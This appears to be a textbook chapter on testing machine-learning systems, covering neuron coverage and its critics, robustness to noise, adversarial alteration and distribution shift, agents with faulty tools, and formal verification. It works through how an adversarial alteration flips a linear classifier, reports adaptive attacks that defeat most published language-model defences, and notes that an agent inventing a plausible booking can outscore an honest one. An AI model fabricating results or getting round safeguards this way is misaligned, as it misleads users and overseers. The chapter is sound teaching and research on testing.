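Code coverage gives almost no information about a neural network, because the program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input executed all the code of most of the systems they tested. They proposed measuring neurons instead. A neuron, or unit, is a small step in the network that combines several numbers into one and passes the result on. Given a set of tests and a threshold t,

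neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The random input that executed all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore is also a tool for differential testing. It starts from an image on which several models agree and adjusts it so that one model disagrees with the others and more neurons become active. Pei and colleagues ran it on 15 models with 132,057 neurons in total and found thousands of errors. In one, a driving model correctly steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The generated inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But the tool optimized for disagreement and coverage together, so the results don't show that increasing coverage exposed the errors.

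Other researchers refined the measure. K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Strong neuron activation coverage counts the neurons that tests push above that range. Surprise coverage is based on how far a test's pattern of neuron outputs lies from the patterns in training. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a version of MC/DC that checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) offer a tool that reports six such measures.

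### Full coverage of a network with two units

A very small network shows what can go wrong. Let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is how many real neurons calculate their output. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

and its output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 3. At x = 1.5 the two units output 1.5 and 0.5. Both are active, so neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is 100%. The network's output is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the test passes. At x = 3, however, the output is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. For any x above 1 the formula simplifies to 2 − x, so the network violates the requirement for every x above 2, which is a third of the permitted range. (Because the network is so small, a proof can cover the whole range at once, as "Proving robustness instead of testing it" explains.)

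Some of the refinements can find the fault. If the training data covered the whole range from 0 to 3, the second unit's output ran from 0 to 2. When that output range is divided in half, covering the upper half requires a test with x above 2, which exposes the fault. But if the training data stopped at x = 2, the measured output range stops at 1, and tests can cover every section without finding the fault. Strong neuron activation coverage would still find it, since it requires outputs above the training range.

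An ordinary program can have the same undetected fault. For example, a program might return x when x is at most 1 and 2 − x otherwise. Tests at 0.5 and 1.5 cover both branches and pass, but the program wrongly returns −1 at 3, so branch coverage does not prove correctness either.

Branches still have an advantage over units, because they usually follow cases in the requirements. A programmer who wrote "if x is at most 1" probably had a reason for treating larger values differently, and a tester can ask what the reason was and what should happen at the far end. Nobody decided that the second unit should become active at 1. In large networks, many neurons don't correspond to any single case. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, point to visualisations of neurons that respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and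 cars.

The quickest way to find the fault in the small network is to ignore its units and test the ends of the range in the requirement, 0 and 3, as testers normally do with conventional software. This works because the network has one input with two known limits, whereas a camera image has thousands of inputs and no obvious ends to test.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They used eight models, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs or driving scenes, and two standard algorithms that alter an image until the model gets it wrong. They extended both algorithms with a term that rewards a more even spread of activity across neurons, which tends to raise coverage. Varying the term's weight and other settings gave them 2,095 test sets containing more than 200,000 images. They then calculated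 how neuron coverage, measured at four thresholds, correlated with three desirable qualities, counting a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

| Desired quality | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model gets more images wrong | 2 | 33 |
| Images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| Outputs spread evenly over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Raising coverage can make a model's outputs less varied. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit, all of which the model classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The model then classified 45% of the altered images as "8". Images of an 8 already activated more neurons than images of other digits did, so making the other images more like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. The researchers also object to coverage as a goal. If one neuron detects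 vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image with both activates both neurons, so a tester who cares only about coverage has no reason to try either object alone.

These results are stronger evidence against trying to raise coverage than against measuring it. Optimizing the image for the added term as well as for the attack was likely to reduce attack success somewhat. On average, success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. This drop does not show whether the better-covered of two existing test sets would find more errors. The researchers report correlations and do not call neuron coverage useless.

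Other studies also raise doubts about coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, rather than to high coverage. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues concluded that coverage-guided test generation was less effective than ordinary adversarial attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated their study, adding a larger model and higher-resolution images, and confirmed this conclusion. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that coverage is also a poor way to decide which tests to run first, although that paper proposes a rival method.

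The evidence is more mixed for errors on unaltered images. In *NPC* (2022), neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose as a test set contained more natural errors, but did not always rise with more adversarial ones. Most of the negative results rely on adversarial examples, so they may not fully apply to a detector's errors on ordinary roads. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and still lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

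### The defenders' reply

Some researchers accept that the early measures failed but think a better one could work. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the mistake was to treat neurons separately. They set out eight requirements for a good measure, including that it should use neurons' exact outputs rather than a threshold, account for how neurons vary together, and need no settings chosen by hand. Their measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), meets all eight. For each layer, it averages the absolute values of the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs across the tests, then adds up the results. More varied outputs give a higher score. In their experiments, NLC outperformed the older measures.

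Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC isn't a coverage measure at all, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed keeping a test only if it raises the score. But the final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests at ±5 come first and 100 if those at ±10 do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

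Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had judged measures partly by whether they ranked test sets in an order fixed in advance, with ordinary test images above slightly altered images that the model still classified the same way. Kim and colleagues checked that order on 101 versions of a model with planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered images exposed 46, so the supposedly weaker set did slightly better.

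Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that coverage differs from the ability to find faults. In conventional testing, one well-chosen test can expose a fault while covering very little of the program, and a test set full of unusual cases may leave the normal ones untried. This also weakens the critics' case against neuron coverage, since a set of adversarial images can have a high success rate without being thorough. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by their response to many kinds of real or planted faults, but no comprehensive collection of real ones exists yet. They do not object to how Yuan and colleagues tested NLC as a guide for generating new inputs, which is probably its most promising use.

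### Covering situations instead of units

Testers can instead measure coverage of the situations a system will meet. Developers of automated vehicles begin with an operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. SMIRK's domain is roughly a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. The requirements, training images and tests therefore don't need to cover snow, but a person or a system must still detect when snow begins to fall. The section "Testing robustness to noise, attack and changed conditions" discusses what the system does then.

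Even a narrow domain contains many combinations. Suppose a team describes each scene by ten factors, such as the light, the road surface, the car's speed and the pedestrian's clothing, and allows four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible scenes. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors occurs together in at least one test, for example dark clothing with a wet road. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 combinations. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

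Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only one or two factors. A detector that misses pedestrians only when dark clothing, a wet road and low sun coincide could pass every pairwise test. Covering every three-way combination guards against this, but there are 7,680 such combinations, which raises the minimum number of tests to 64.

One test per combination is often enough for conventional code, but a learned detector may find one darkly dressed pedestrian on a wet road and miss the next, so testers need many images of each combination and must report a detection rate. A few dozen scenes can easily require thousands of images. Pairwise testing also gives rare and common situations equal weight, so its results do not give the failure rate in use. Estimating that rate requires an operational profile (see "How much testing a failure-rate claim needs").

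Despite these limits, an uncovered situation, like an uncovered branch but unlike an uncovered neuron, shows engineers what to test next. People chose the factors because they matter for the task, so an engineer who sees that no test combines dark clothing with a wet road can add one. However, the quality of the list depends on the people who wrote it. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which tries to avoid that dependence by having a second network learn the factors from data. Testers then cover combinations of the learned factors. This coverage correlates strongly with finding faults. But a network can learn only factors that vary in its data, so it would not learn about darkness from a collection with no night-time images.

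### Choosing tests for agents

Tests of AI agents are expensive because each one may involve many model calls and a long series of actions, so developers may want to run only some of them after changing a prompt or a tool. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks, with between 12 and 101 agents per benchmark. None of these methods uses the agent's internal workings or past results. The researchers measured how well each selection estimated an agent's success rate on the full benchmark and how many failures it exposed.

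Older methods from conventional testing gave the best estimates of the success rate. One of them, category partition, groups tasks by visible features, such as which software project they come from, how long the description is and whether it includes an error trace. It then takes one task from each group in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. Running GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks instead of 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

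A different selection method worked better for finding failures. A separate language model judged how difficult each task was, and the hardest tasks were run first. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the tasks chosen this way exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. A developer who treated the hard tasks as a fair sample would report a success rate of 47%, while the random sample suggests about 73%. Some of the extra failures may also be due to errors in the benchmark, since OpenAI found serious flaws in many of the tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

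A selection can be no more complete than the benchmark it comes from. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes measuring test coverage for agents along five dimensions: the tools an agent uses, the decision paths it takes, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets and the models it runs on. Tools are the closest to branches in conventional code, because developers chose them for a purpose and can list them. If an agent that handles loans can issue refunds but never does so in any test, the gap is easy to see and fill. Decision paths are harder to count, since an agent can take a different one each time it runs. Bhardwaj proves that adding tests never lowers these scores, a property that NLC lacks. The main experimental results concern how efficiently the framework detects that an agent has got worse, so it is still unknown whether higher coverage finds more failures in agents.

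## Testing robustness to noise, attack and changed conditions

Tests can cover every listed situation and still use only clean images, working sensors and timely replies from other programs. Robustness is about how a system behaves when those conditions don't hold. The IEEE's software engineering glossary, which Zhang and colleagues quote, defines it as the degree to which a system can function correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The program with the 10-metre braking rule might receive a distance of minus 4 metres, or no reading at all. A robust version would discard the invalid reading and warn the driver, while a fragile one might crash, or store the missing value as zero and brake on an empty road.

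### Fuzzing and fault injection

Testers fuzz a program by feeding it large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So sent random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. They didn't need to know the correct output for each input, because a text editor should not crash no matter what someone types. Fuzzing therefore avoids most of the oracle problem.

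Fault injection disturbs a program's surroundings instead of its inputs. Testers cut a network connection, delay a message or make another program return an error. They do this deliberately because many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). Some companies inject faults into live systems, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for instance, shuts down servers at random to check that the overall system starts new ones. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), such experiments investigate resilience, not functional correctness. For example, they can show that a film service stayed up, but not that it recommended the right films.

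Both methods also work on the conventional code around a model. For example, a fuzzer can check that a damaged image file doesn't crash a pedestrian braking system. But the detector inside that system returns a valid output for any grid of numbers of the right size, including random static. If light fog makes it miss a pedestrian, it returns an empty list of boxes, which is also the correct output for an empty road, so a tester who looks only for software crashes won't notice the error.

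### Robustness as a fall in correctness

Since the failure is a wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues define a learned system's robustness through its correctness:

r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

Robustness can be measured as r = E(S) − E(δ(S)), where E(S) is the correctness of the system S and δ(S) is the same system after a disturbance to its data, learning program or software framework. A smaller r means the system is more robust. For example, a detector that is right on 93% of clear images and 81% of foggy ones has r = 0.12 for fog.

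A low r does not mean that a system is good, because a model that is consistently wrong can also have a low r, just as it can pass a metamorphic test. r is also the same for a fall from 90% to 80% as for a fall from 30% to 20%, although the second system has lost a third of its correct answers. Some researchers therefore divide the disturbed score by the original one, which gives 0.89 and 0.67 in these two cases.

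A stricter definition applies to one input at a time. A model h is locally robust at x, within a distance δ, if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ δ

Here δ is a number, and p determines how testers measure distance. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, and with p = 0, it is the number of values that changed.

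This definition doesn't mention the right answer, so testers can check local robustness without labels, as they can a metamorphic relation. A model can't be locally robust at every input if it can output both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", because it must switch between them somewhere, and a tiny alteration can change the class of an image near that point. Testers therefore require local robustness only at chosen inputs, usually the items in a test set.

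The value of r depends on the disturbance. Testers use three kinds, which lead to different calculations.

| Disturbance | Correctness afterwards | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Pr[h(x + noise) = c(x)] | Average over many disturbances |
| Worst-case alteration | Pr[h(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within δ of x] | Share of inputs that survive every permitted change |
| Distribution shift | Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x from a new distribution D′ | Average over new inputs |

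### Random corruption

Corruption tests are the closest of the three to conventional stress testing. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich altered the ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. This produces 75 altered copies of each image. The original labels still apply, so the extra tests need only computing time.

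*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classifies tests with deliberately disturbed inputs as accelerated testing. In conventional accelerated testing, for example, engineers run an electronic component hot so that it fails in weeks instead of years. For many components, a physical model of how heat speeds up ageing lets them convert hours at high temperature into years of use. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting a detector's accuracy in simulated fog into missed pedestrians per thousand kilometres. A corruption test can compare two detectors or find the severity at which one stops working, but it does not give a failure rate.

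A corruption test also stops measuring robustness to unfamiliar conditions once its corruptions appear in the training data. Fanfei Li, Thomas Klein and colleagues argue in *LAION-C* (2025) that this has happened to the 2019 test, because today's models learn from huge collections of web images that already contain blur and compression. Scores on it are now too high to distinguish models well. The researchers designed six new distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, and current models found these much harder. Even so, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, so the older finding that people cope with distorted images better than models no longer holds in general.

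### Worst-case alteration

Random noise is a weak test of what an attacker can do with adversarial examples. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that people often find the alterations hard or impossible to detect. (EU law treats accidents and attacks under separate headings, as "From ethics guideline to law and technical standards" explains.)

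A simple classifier shows why the two tests can give different results. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. For one photograph, the total is 0.5. Each number can then change by at most 8/255, about 0.031, which is hard to see.

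An attacker who knows the weights lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change reduces the total by 0.01 × 8/255, and all 3,072 reductions add up:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The total falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and the pedestrian disappears from the output.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out. The standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

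√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

A fall of 0.5 would be almost 29 standard deviations, so random changes will practically never cause one. An attacker needs only about half of the permitted change to make the classifier fail on this photograph, but a tester could try random changes for years and conclude that the classifier is safe there.

The ratio between the two effects is √3,072, or about 55, and it grows with the size of the image, reaching about 1,700 for a photograph with three million numbers. These figures don't apply directly to real networks, which are not linear, but small changes can accumulate in them in much the same way. Conventional programs can also fail on rare inputs that random tests miss, but the classifier above has no single faulty weight for an engineer to correct.

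### A score that a better attack can lower

Nobody can try every permitted alteration of a photograph, so testers use an algorithm to search for one that makes the classifier fail. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 unaltered images, and the search succeeds on 350 of those. The tester reports 60% accuracy under attack. The 350 failures are certain, because the tester has the altered images. The other 600 images may also have alterations that cause errors, which the search missed. If a second algorithm finds such alterations for 100 of them, the same classifier's measured accuracy drops to 50%.

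Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. More searching can lower it but never raise it. (The section "Proving robustness instead of testing it" covers methods that give a guaranteed lower bound.) Corruption scores estimate an average, so they can be too high or too low.

The bound is least informative when developers test a defence with the same attacks they built it to stop. Many published defences performed well against a fixed set of attacks but failed against attacks designed to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 recent defences for language models. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A robustness score therefore means little unless the testers also report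 how hard they tried to break the defence and whether they knew how it worked.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Developers can make a classifier harder to attack by including altered images in its training, but it then usually makes more mistakes on unaltered ones. Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that this loss of accuracy is sometimes unavoidable.

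Suppose, roughly as in their argument, that an object belongs to class +1 or −1 and a model receives one strong clue and 400 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is 0.2 for class +1 and −0.2 for class −1. The mean of all 400 has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. However, an attacker who can shift every number by 0.4 reverses the average of the weak clues, and a model that relies on them is then almost always wrong. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong clue, because it lowers +1 only to 0.6. A model that uses only the strong clue therefore stays 95% accurate under attack, but gives up the nearly perfect accuracy that the weak clues provide on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no way of combining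 the clues avoids this trade-off. In this setting, any model with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% under attack.

Real images may not be like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues, measured the distances between images in several standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs, even the closest two training images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value. That is almost seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to training methods. Their result shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one, and the trade-off has so far persisted in practice.

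Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues reported one of the strongest results on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their classifier reached 74% accuracy under attack and about 94% on unaltered images, compared with nearly 100% on unaltered images for the best ordinary classifiers. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% at most. People also reached only about 90% on the altered images, because some of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. The original label was no longer the right answer for those images, so part of the remaining gap is an oracle problem.

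Giving up some accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness to attack may be worthwhile, depending on how often attacks occur. Suppose one classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and none of the attacked ones, while a more robust classifier is right on 94% of ordinary inputs and 74% of attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust classifier is better only when attackers alter more than about 6% of inputs. But attackers choose when to attack, and the errors they choose to cause may do much more harm than average ones.

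### Distribution shift

Conditions can also change without anyone altering an image. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images are in a different format from those the model learned from. A model can also cause a shift itself, as when a film recommender gradually changes what its users like.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tested a very mild shift by collecting a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test set generally also did better on the new one, which suggested that developers had not simply tuned their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset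 Replication* (2020), by Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been selected. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. A large drop in accuracy under distribution shift may therefore reflect harder inputs as well as a fragile model, so it helps to know how well people do on the same inputs.

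Models with equal scores on a held-out test set can differ in robustness. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on corrupted ones. Medical models that examined photographs of the retina also differed much more when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two conventional programs that pass the same tests can also behave differently outside those tests, but engineers can compare their code. The developers of these models had no reason to prefer one to another until they tested them under changed conditions.

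Some shifts, such as snowfall for SMIRK, take a system outside its operational design domain. If a monitor like SMIRK's flags the change, the rest of the system has to respond safely. A driver-assistance system can ignore its detections and leave the braking to the driver, but a driverless car has to slow down or stop.

Testers have to measure how often such a monitor misses a real change and how often it raises a false alarm. At SMIRK's ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several flagged images in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. The reduction is also smaller than it would be if errors on successive images were independent, because consecutive images look alike.

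### Rewording a question

Testers reword a question to check whether a language model still gives the same answer, much as they add fog or noise to images to test image models. The results vary widely with the model and the task. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points on reworded science questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve meaning lowered performance on popular benchmarks by up to about 21%.

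Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six benchmarks with about 265,000 reworded questions. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Recht and colleagues had found the same pattern with new photographs. A benchmark can therefore be a reasonable guide to which model is better even when it overstates how good the models are.

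A model's score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then loses ten of those after rewording and gains ten others, r is zero although 20 verdicts have changed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 13 models. They set the models to pick the most likely answer every time, so that any differences would come from the wording rather than random sampling. ("Repeated runs and new versions" covers variation on identical inputs.) On the factual questions, they graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

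GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common verdict across different wordings of each question, the figure was 38.4%. But that verdict differed from the original one on 13.9% of the questions, and almost 30% of the questions received at least two different verdicts. For one small model on another benchmark, 23% of verdicts changed while accuracy stayed exactly the same. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which matters less to a user than losing a correct answer.

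These tests also depend on the rewording preserving the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues used a language model to write the new versions and two automatic checks to reject those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92 to 98% asked the same thing. A few unfaithful versions probably remain, and a single one can give a question a second verdict. This makes the 30% figure less reliable than the 13.9%, which depends on the majority of versions. The models tested were also not the strongest available in 2026, and larger models were generally more consistent.

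Agents can be sensitive to wording too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rewrote task instructions the way hurried users type, with abbreviations, typos and fragments. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. A research agent that misreads the question may start with the wrong web search and build every later step on it.

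### Giving agents broken tools

Fault injection becomes relevant again with agents, because they depend on tools that can fail like any other software. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. He gave six models 24 tasks involving simulated file systems, travel bookings, share trading and similar services, and injected a single fault into most of the 1,920 runs. In some runs a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter name. In others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

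Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it silently returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of wrong-value cases regardless of the fault, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the rest. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models that received it. Kraishan judged detection from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

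A conventional check of the final state would have missed most of this. After a silently wrong value, agents left the simulated service in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, nearly as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). The wrong value mainly affected what the agent told the user. As with the detector in fog, the output looks normal and nothing crashes.

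Conventional remedies such as retries work for conventional faults such as timeouts. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents in 120 scenarios with 12 kinds of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77, and in most failures the agent confidently used wrong tool output. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeout faults from as low as 30% to 100%. They did not help with out-of-date values, because asking again usually returns the same old value. The agent still passed only three or four in ten of those cases.

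Researchers disagree about how much damage tool faults do. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults. By contrast, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found that faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still completed between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and the surrounding software, so the faults mostly led to poor answers rather than crashes. Of the two models, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its score than the one with 20 billion.

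Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the faults injected. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on problems reported by users and developers of real tools, and 91% of the faults in their mix were permanent. They call this a stress test, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that goes away. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) fell between these two, rejecting 10% of tool calls at random, and performance dropped noticeably. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance of having at least one rejected.

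If a permanent fault disables the only tool that can look up a booking, no agent can complete the task, and the best response is to tell the user so. Pan and colleagues argue that testers should count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the information it needs and stops or asks a person for help. An agent that does this is likely to score low on task completion, and one that makes up a plausible booking may score higher.

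## Proving robustness instead of testing it

When an attack on a classifier fails, testers cannot tell whether the classifier is robust or the attack was weak. Formal verification can sometimes settle the question with a mathematical proof that covers every allowed input. Engineers developed the method for conventional code, and researchers have since adapted it to neural networks.

### What a proof about code covers

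The repaired braking program converts the radar reading to metres and compares it with 10. Its specification requires the brake to be on below 10 metres and off otherwise. An engineer can prove that the program meets this specification by considering two cases. If the distance is below 10 metres, the comparison succeeds and the program applies the brake. If the distance is 10 metres or more, the comparison fails and the brake stays off. Every distance falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers them all. The same proof fails in the first case for the original program, which confused feet with metres.

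Such a proof needs a precise specification and code whose every step has an exact meaning. For a real program, the engineer also needs a mathematical model of the processor and operating system that run it. People usually write long proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq or Lean that checks every step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the C compiler CompCert as one of the first large successes, in 2005.

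### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The same account reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

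The project started from the fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. Fuzzing tries random inputs, whereas Claude's proofs show that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs assume a modelled Linux environment and a RISC-V processor, an open design that is easier to model than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 program.

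The Anthropic proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because a proof attempt fails if the statement being proved is false.

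Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense when it writes a proof, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid step. But the checker does not test whether the statement was worth proving. A library that turned every photograph into a black square could still be proved never to crash. Claude did prove more about one piece of code, the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software, by showing that it conforms to the published standard for the format. That was possible because people had already written the standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

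Easier proofs therefore help with the conventional code around a model, but they don't settle what to prove about the model itself. A network's code is easy to analyse, since it consists mostly of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. But proving that a pedestrian detector's code never crashes doesn't show that it detects pedestrians. Researchers who verify networks therefore need to prove something about the outputs. They most often choose local robustness, which requires the output to stay the same for every input within a set distance of a chosen one.

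### Bounding a small network

The network from the section on completeness shows how such a proof works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Its output is never negative for x from 0 to 1.5, and a verifier can prove this without trying individual values. The simplest method is to compute interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each step could produce.

| Step | x from 0 to 1.5 | x from 0 to 1 | x from 1 to 1.5 |
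|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| x − 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
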